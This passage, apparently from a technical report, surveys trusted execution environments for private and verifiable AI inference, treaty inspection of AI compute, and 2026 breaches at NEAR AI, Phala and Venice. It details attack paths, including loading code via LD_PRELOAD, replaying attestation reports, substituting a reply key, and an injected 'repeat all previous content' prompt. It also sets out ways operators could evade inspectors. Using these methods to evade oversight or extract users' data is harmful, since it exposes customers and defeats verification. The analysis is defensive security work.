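| No other model | Can check this for its own replies | Cannot tell what other customers received | Cannot tell what ran on machines outside the inspection |

The customer is best placed to check the last claim, because it receives the reply and can reject any text without a valid signature. Its software has to check the signature on the final text and on the right connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a client may verify one server and send its data to another.

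A safety auditor mainly wants to tie a test result to a specific model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that claims about an AI system must refer to something fixed, and proposes signing outputs with a key attested to a TEE. Any change to the configuration would then change the attestation report. Tinfoil (2026) describes a "verifiable clean room", in which the laboratory supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the test. Both agree on the program beforehand and receive proof of what ran. The auditor can then certify those weights, but only customers can check whether they are being served the same ones.

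An inspector would check rules that two rival states had agreed on. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, gives examples of rules the United States and China might accept. Developers would give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to every checkpoint (a saved version of a model). They would also need approval before deploying a model, even for use only by their own staff. An inspector could compare the weight hash in an attestation report with the list of approved checkpoints. But when a company uses a model internally, there is no outside customer to reject unsigned replies.

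### TEEs in AI governance

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues for using TEEs to enforce rules on AI. Governments may want every request to a powerful model to pass through safety filters and access controls, but enforcing this by reading everyone's conversations would amount to mass surveillance. With attestation, an inspector could confirm that the serving software always applies the filters without seeing what anyone wrote.

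The second argument is that governments could build on technology that companies have their own commercial reasons to improve. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already offer private AI services based on confidential VMs because customers want privacy. An inspector's check would be much like the one a customer's software makes when it connects to these services.

Researchers disagree about how soon this could work. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates attested inference as "near-term" and argues that companies could meet a legal requirement within two to three years by adapting existing infrastructure. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) judges that verifiable inference is not ready for production at the scale of the largest models. These views, both published in September 2026, are compatible if the remaining work is mostly engineering. The TEE hardware was on sale,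 but *Beyond Training* found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer attested inference through their APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

#### Serving users from outside the TEE

A company could run an approved model in a TEE for the inspector while answering its users with another model on ordinary servers. It could also edit the TEE's replies before passing them on. In both cases, every attestation report would still be valid, because attestation gives evidence only about the machine that produced the report.

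Signed outputs let users catch both tricks, but only if their software checks every reply and rejects those that fail. If a regulator required apps and browsers to do this, any user could expose a company that served the public from outside the TEE. The requirement would not address internal use or users who cooperate with the company.

To verify a treaty, inspectors would therefore also need to know where the capable chips are and what each one is doing. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post that presents the same research as MIRI's overview, argues that totals are not enough. Inspectors who knew how much computation went into training a model, or what share of a data centre serves users, would still learn little about whether a developer is secretly building or deploying a forbidden system.

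#### Evidence without a trusted chip

Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem. A state that relies on attestation must trust that a foreign-made chip has no hidden way to sign a false report, and it cannot easily inspect the chip to check. If the suspected cheater owns the machine, the inspector also has to secure it physically. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that methods tied to confidential GPUs do not extend to other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

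One alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was correct while keeping the weights secret. It requires no trust in the chip, but it is slow to produce. In the most efficient system that *FlashProve-Next* cites, this takes about 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as processing the prompt on an ordinary server. These proofs also cover a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, whose output can differ from the real model's.

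Another alternative is for inspectors to repeat some of the work on a computer they trust. GPUs round numbers differently depending on the hardware, the software and the requests they process together, so inspectors have had to accept approximate matches, and a cheater can hide changes within that tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inspectors can repeat the work exactly if the operator records the right information and the software avoids certain operations. An emulator reproduced the results of several NVIDIA GPU models without the same hardware. Inspectors can then use the rounding errors as evidence of which software and hardware the operator used.

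The inspector's computer needs the weights and the original prompts to repeat the work, and the operator may not want to hand them over. The computer also needs a record of the computation, which an operator running a forbidden model on an undeclared machine will not provide.

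## Breaches of attested AI services and proofs about the software inside, 2026

Approved code may have a flaw that exposes a hospital's patient notes, even if the hospital has matched the code, the weights and the reply to their hashes. In November 2026, two services that sell attested inference reported break-ins that exposed customers' requests, and a researcher showed how an insider could read a third service's replies. An audit of WhatsApp's AI service had found similar weaknesses before anyone could exploit them.

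### The audit of WhatsApp's AI service

WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' devices, which prevents its owner, Meta, from reading them. Summarizing a long chat requires a model that runs on a server, so Meta built a system that decrypts messages only inside SEV-SNP confidential VMs with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes the security company's pre-launch audit, which found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Four of the issues could have led a client to accept a valid signature from a machine it should not have trusted.

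Meta's system measured its code and then loaded files containing environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD names a library to load before any other. An insider at Meta could have used it to load code that copied every message to another server, without changing the measurement. Meta's software now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols in these variables and checks for dangerous ones such as LD_PRELOAD, so the protection depends on how well this filter works.

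When a virtual machine (VM) starts, the hypervisor gives it ACPI tables, which describe the available hardware. The attestation measurement did not cover these tables. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device that needs access to arbitrary memory, and the VM would have granted that access, exposing messages and encryption keys. Meta wrote a bootloader that verifies signatures on the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

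The WhatsApp client used to read the version of AMD's firmware from the attestation report, which that same firmware writes. If version 10 had a known flaw and the client required version 20, an attacker who had broken into version 10 could write "20" in the report. On SEV-SNP, however, the signing key depends on the firmware version, and AMD's certificate for the key records the true version. The client now reads the version from the certificate and compares it with minimum values in its own source code. This detects a false version number as long as the attacker has only version 10's key. It would not help on the first-generation chips whose key seed researchers extracted.

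The report contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client, so users could not tell whether it was fresh. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have copied its report and TLS keys, set up a fake server anywhere and shown the old report indefinitely to every user who connected. Meta added the random number from the client's TLS handshake to each report, so an old report no longer passes. That number alone does not stop a live relay, and Trail of Bits recommends a value derived from the handshake, as in attestation with exported authenticators.

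Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly before launch. It did not fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and published its reasons. Because of physical attacks, it also restricted which processors the service trusts. It publishes the identities of authorised hosts in external logs, but outsiders still could not fully reproduce the VM images.

Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to implementation and deployment, not to the idea of a TEE, and expects other services to repeat them. Cure53 (2026) found such flaws in ExpressVPN's AI service, which never verified the attestation or the signature of AMD's chip-specific key. Another serious flaw let an attacker alter the enclave's configuration. Trail of Bits thinks that negative testing, which feeds a system malicious input or makes its components misbehave, would have caught many of the problems at WhatsApp. For instance,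 replaying an old attestation report to the client would have exposed the missing freshness check.

### Planted secrets

Ordinary AI providers also have trouble keeping data private. Many offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing unique links and credentials and watched for anyone who used them. As The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) explains, each secret could be learned in only one place, so any use of it meant somebody had read the prompt.

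The researchers found thefts at three providers, none of which had noticed. In the largest case, the attacker stole every planted key sent during a few short periods in late October. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it first arrived. Encrypting prompts so that nothing can decrypt them before they reach a TEE should defeat this kind of copying.

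OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, responded by dropping three of them. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also announced that it had removed 125 endpoints from its list of those eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). OpenRouter did not name the three providers, but Miller says they appear to be AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Of these, only Phala deals exclusively in TEE-based inference. TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one of the three dropped is more than their share of traffic would predict, but three cases are too few to compare the safety of TEE providers with that of others.

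### NEAR AI: a flaw in the attested software

NEAR AI runs models in confidential VMs using the model server SGLang. SGLang's route for updating model weights can execute code contained in the data it receives. SGLang's developers intended an administrator password to protect this route, but Miller found that NEAR AI's configurations never set one.

NEAR AI's own proxy separated the administrative routes from the internet. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a bug in the proxy to reach one of the routes from outside and ran malicious code inside the TEE.

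According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker reached other systems from there, took account details of about 100 users, and copied chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that were not running in a TEE. NEAR AI fixed the vulnerability on all its servers, replaced its credentials and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) adds that NEAR AI had not disclosed which SGLang versions were affected or whether the server handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which runs one of its models in NEAR AI's TEEs.

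The hardware blocked access by the host and the operator, but the attacker got in through the service's own request path. The malicious code arrived after start-up, so the launch measurement still matched, and a customer who had checked everything would still have sent the prompt.

### Phala: a server in bypass mode

According to Miller, the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard that the TEE did not protect. The breach did not involve a flaw in the model server. Kang says the attacker could read inference requests even though the TEE hardware worked as designed.

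Phala's documentation warns customers that its gateway decrypts requests before passing them on, so prompts exist inside the gateway as plain text. A compromised monitoring dashboard could expose those prompts if it received them. Their privacy therefore depends on the gateway running in the mode that customers expect.

Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already warned that Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that Miller maintains, had also reported a related problem with the Phala models sold through the RedPill service. These models started from development images of the operating system, which included a remote-login program. A start-up script gave anyone holding a key supplied by the operator full administrative access to the VM.

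That script was part of the measured configuration, so anyone who read the attested script could see the login. A client that only compared the measurement with the value Phala expected would have accepted the configuration. According to the registry, no check by the client could fix the vulnerability, but Phala could fix it by switching to the production image, which has no remote-login program. Miller does not establish that the login was the bypass involved in November.

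Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a separate incident in June, in which a flaw in a cloud interface let an attacker change some customers' confidential VMs and add a malicious start-up script. The script may have read secrets after the VMs had decrypted them. Phala told the affected customers to replace their VMs and secrets.

### Venice: a reply key outside the encryption

Venice resells models that run in other companies' TEEs. Venice's documentation promises that the user's device encrypts each prompt and that only the TEE can decrypt it. The reply has to come back encrypted too, and the flaw was in how the TEE learned which key to use:

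1. The user's software creates a temporary key pair, checks the TEE's attestation and obtains the TEE's public key.
2. It encrypts the prompt with a key that only it and the TEE can compute. It sends its own public key in a header outside the encryption.
3. Venice's server receives the request and rewrites the header before passing the request on. An insider, or someone who has broken into the server, can substitute another public key.
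4. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply to the key in the header. Whoever made the substitution can read it.

A security researcher who goes by KTibow reported the flaw in November. KTibow also pointed out that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction such as "repeat all previous content" to make the model repeat the conversation. Miller describes the substitution as a possible attack and does not report that anyone has used it to steal replies.

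The attested program in step 4 behaves as its published source code specifies, so its measurement is correct. The mistake is in the protocol, which lets Venice's server replace the reply key unnoticed. The client could prevent this by putting the key inside the encrypted prompt. Symbolic protocol analysis can find such mistakes, but only if the model includes the header and the reply.

Venice's users also depend on a second party's checks. According to *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, encryption ends at an attested router, not at the machine that runs the model. The router verifies that machine and opens a new encrypted connection to it. Users see only the result of this verification and have to trust it because the router's code is attested.

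### What volunteer auditors saw

Miller knows of only one professional audit, zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* from 2025, which examined the toolkit that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encrypted mode are built on. dstack supplies the operating-system image, handles keys and manages the VMs, while applications such as SGLang run on top of it in containers. Miller also found no private-inference service covered by a bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws.

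Volunteers do most of the remaining work, looking for places where the host could change what runs without altering the attestation evidence.

teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every software image that NEAR AI released from July onwards, dozens in all. In August its reviews noted that SGLang's administrative routes had no password. In September they noted that only the proxy protected those routes. They missed the flaw in the proxy and did not realise that one of the routes could run code. In its own account of the incident, teemoon acknowledges that its audits "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of the attack.

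Four volunteer reviews since March had covered the Venice code without finding the problem with the reply key. One was Miller's own, and two were by Juraj Bednar, who wrote a program for encrypting Venice prompts. Bednar had AI models help with his August audit. In a summary posted as Juraj (2026), he concluded that the design did not guarantee end-to-end encryption or the absence of logging. He was right about the guarantee, although he had not found this flaw. The reviews may have missed it because the usual method concentrates on which program runs, and the flaw concerned who could read that program's output.

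Automated checks have the same blind spot. Miller's registry requests evidence from each provider daily and checks, for example, the nonce, the signatures and the key's link to the report. Only one of the 22 entries listed in May passed every required check, a Venice model advertised as end-to-end encrypted. Many of the others failed because the service did not respond or supplied no evidence. The registry gave NEAR AI its better rating, Stage 1, six months before the break-in. It warns that passing the automated checks does not mean inference is private. It also discloses that it relied on a Phala program that read Intel's and NVIDIA's signed results without checking the signatures.

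The public work was still useful. The registry found the operator login at Phala, and a stricter client program detected that NEAR AI was serving a Qwen model to a user who had asked for DeepSeek-V3.1. Outsiders could not have found these problems in a service that publishes neither its code nor its measurements. But a published finding protects customers only if the provider fixes the problem or the customers' software refuses to connect.

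### Confine

A proof about software covers every path that its formal model allows, including paths that reviewers can miss after months of reading the code. Confine, which Kang presented in December 2026, applies such proofs to AI inference, much as Ironclad Apps combined attestation with proofs about small applications in 2014. Confine consists of two separate systems, Verity and Bastion.

| | Verity | Bastion |
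|---|---|---|
| Code | A service designed for verification | The executable compiled from unmodified llama2.c |
| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout |
| Correct inference | Proved | Outside the theorem |
| Where output may go | The requesting client's encrypted channel | One private pipe |
| Files | Not the subject of the main theorem | The program cannot create, modify or delete any |
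| Data from earlier requests | Cannot affect a successful reply | Outside the theorem |

#### Verity's theorem

Verity's main result has two parts. A successful reply depends only on the current request and the approved model, and it returns through the encrypted channel of the client that made the request. For a request r, the approved model M, and any two states s and s′ that earlier work may have left in memory, the first part amounts to

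reply(r, M, s) = reply(r, M, s′)

whenever both runs succeed. This is a form of noninterference, with earlier customers' data as the secret and the next customer as the observer.

Ordinary memory safety would not be enough to keep one user's data from affecting another user's reply. While a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Suppose the cache has room for eight entries. Alice's request about her medical record fills all eight, and Bob's next request overwrites the first five. If a bug makes the program read six entries for Bob, the sixth still holds Alice's data. A memory-safety check would not catch the error because the read stays inside the cache, but Bob's reply now depends on Alice's record and the equation fails.

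The second part concerns the kind of failure found at Venice. If the specification identifies the requesting client by something an intermediary cannot alter, a service that encrypts a reply to a substituted key violates it. A reader therefore has to check how the specification defines "requesting client".

Verity also proves properties of how the service creates worker processes and reuses private memory. It also analyzes leakage through computation and memory access, which a theorem about replies alone would miss. Kang's group supplements the proofs with evidence about the compiled code and with tests.

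#### Bastion's theorem

Verity's approach requires a new program. Bastion starts from an existing one, llama2.c, a small open-source C program that runs Llama 2 models on a CPU. Kang's group and the company Intrinsic Technologies proved that its executable cannot create, modify or delete files, and that

for all weights w in the supported layout and every run with w: if the program writes output to d, then d is the private pipe.

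A pipe passes data from one program to another on the same machine. The theorem rules out a prompt log on disk, whether from a programmer's debugging code or an attacker exploiting a bug. It holds for any model weights, so nobody can build a model file that triggers such a leak. The proof covers the executable, so a compiler error cannot silently invalidate it.

The theorem does not show that the program runs the model correctly. A reply could be nonsense, or come from weights that the customer never approved, without violating the theorem. The theorem also does not cover the program at the other end of the pipe, which has to encrypt the reply for the right customer. If that program writes a log, the prompt may still end up on disk.

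#### What both theorems assume

Both proofs help a customer only if the attestation is sound and the client checks it before sending anything.

Programs rely on the operating system to open files and write data, so a proof about a program's effects holds only if the operating system behaves as the proof assumes. The system must also start the verified executable unchanged. The flaw that Trail of Bits found at WhatsApp could have let an insider load malicious code alongside an intact executable. A proof about the executable alone would not have covered that code.

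### From llama2.c to a production server

NVIDIA's benchmarks include a model with 397 billion parameters, more than 600 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. The difference in size is easier to handle than the code that makes a production server fast and manageable, because the same loop can process a small or large matrix.

Production servers such as SGLang run on GPUs and process many customers' requests at once. Some share parts of the key-value cache between customers to avoid repeating computation, and Kang cites research in which such sharing leaked prompts. A proof about SGLang would need a specification for each such feature and for the server's administrative routes. It would also have to cover the GPU programs or assume they are correct. NVIDIA's CUDA libraries and GPU firmware are closed source.

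Bastion's rule about output would not be enough on a shared server. An attacker who took control of SGLang could put another customer's prompt into the reply to the attacker's own request. The reply would leave through the permitted pipe without breaking any rule about files or output. Verity's equation rules this out, but the equation is much harder to prove for a program that is designed to handle many requests together.

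#### Cheaper proofs

Proofs became much easier to produce in 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved the main security properties of the machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. The proof is about 350 times as long as Komodo's, and the trusted specification is about six times as long.

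Similar projects have covered software other than libsignal. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about the complete run of a Linux program on x86 processors, including its copy of the standard C library. Zellic and V12 produced the proof by combining frontier AI models with expert guidance, and they believe it is the first published proof of this kind.

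None of these projects verified a GPU inference server, but they weaken the objection that doing so would require too much proof. The specification can still be wrong. If a specification for Venice's service had allowed the TEE to encrypt replies to any key in the header, a proof that the software met it would still have been valid.

### Smaller software, public audits or proofs

The four cases point to different remedies:

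| Failure | Smaller software | Continuous public audit | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's unmeasured settings | Fewer settings to misuse | Possible if outsiders can see the start-up code | Only if the proof includes start-up |
| NEAR AI's administrative route | Removing the route blocks this attack | Volunteers saw the missing password but not the whole attack | Can rule out input that becomes running code |
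| Phala's bypass mode | Production images can leave out development features | Volunteers reported related problems beforehand | No help if clients accept the unproved mode |
| Venice's reply key | Little help | Four reviews missed it before KTibow found it | Can rule it out if the specification covers the reply |

Removing software is the easiest remedy and the one providers can apply soonest. A service that never changes its weights while running does not need a route for changing them, and a production VM for private inference does not need operator login. Removing such features also simplifies audits and proofs. Performance limits how much providers can remove, since a program as simple as llama2.c lacks the GPU support that a commercial service depends on.

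Public audit is the only one of the three that can track a running service, including which image the operator loaded today. It works best for facts that a program can check, such as a development image or an unexpected model name. At NEAR AI and Venice, it has a poor record of catching flaws that arise from a combination of details, and volunteers have no duty to look. Paid audits and bug bounties would be an inexpensive improvement, because these services have had few of either.

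Proof gives the strongest assurance about the code it covers, but it is also the hardest kind of assurance to keep current. NEAR AI released dozens of images in about four months, and a proof about one of them would have needed checking, and often repair, for each of the others.

For a production service, it therefore makes sense to begin with the programs that decrypt requests, choose the key for each reply and control what leaves the VM. These could be much smaller than SGLang, and Venice's protocol and NEAR AI's proxy failed at these steps. If each customer also had a separate copy of the model server, a compromised copy could expose only that customer's data. This would lose the efficiency of sharing a GPU, which is a large part of why hosted models are cheap.
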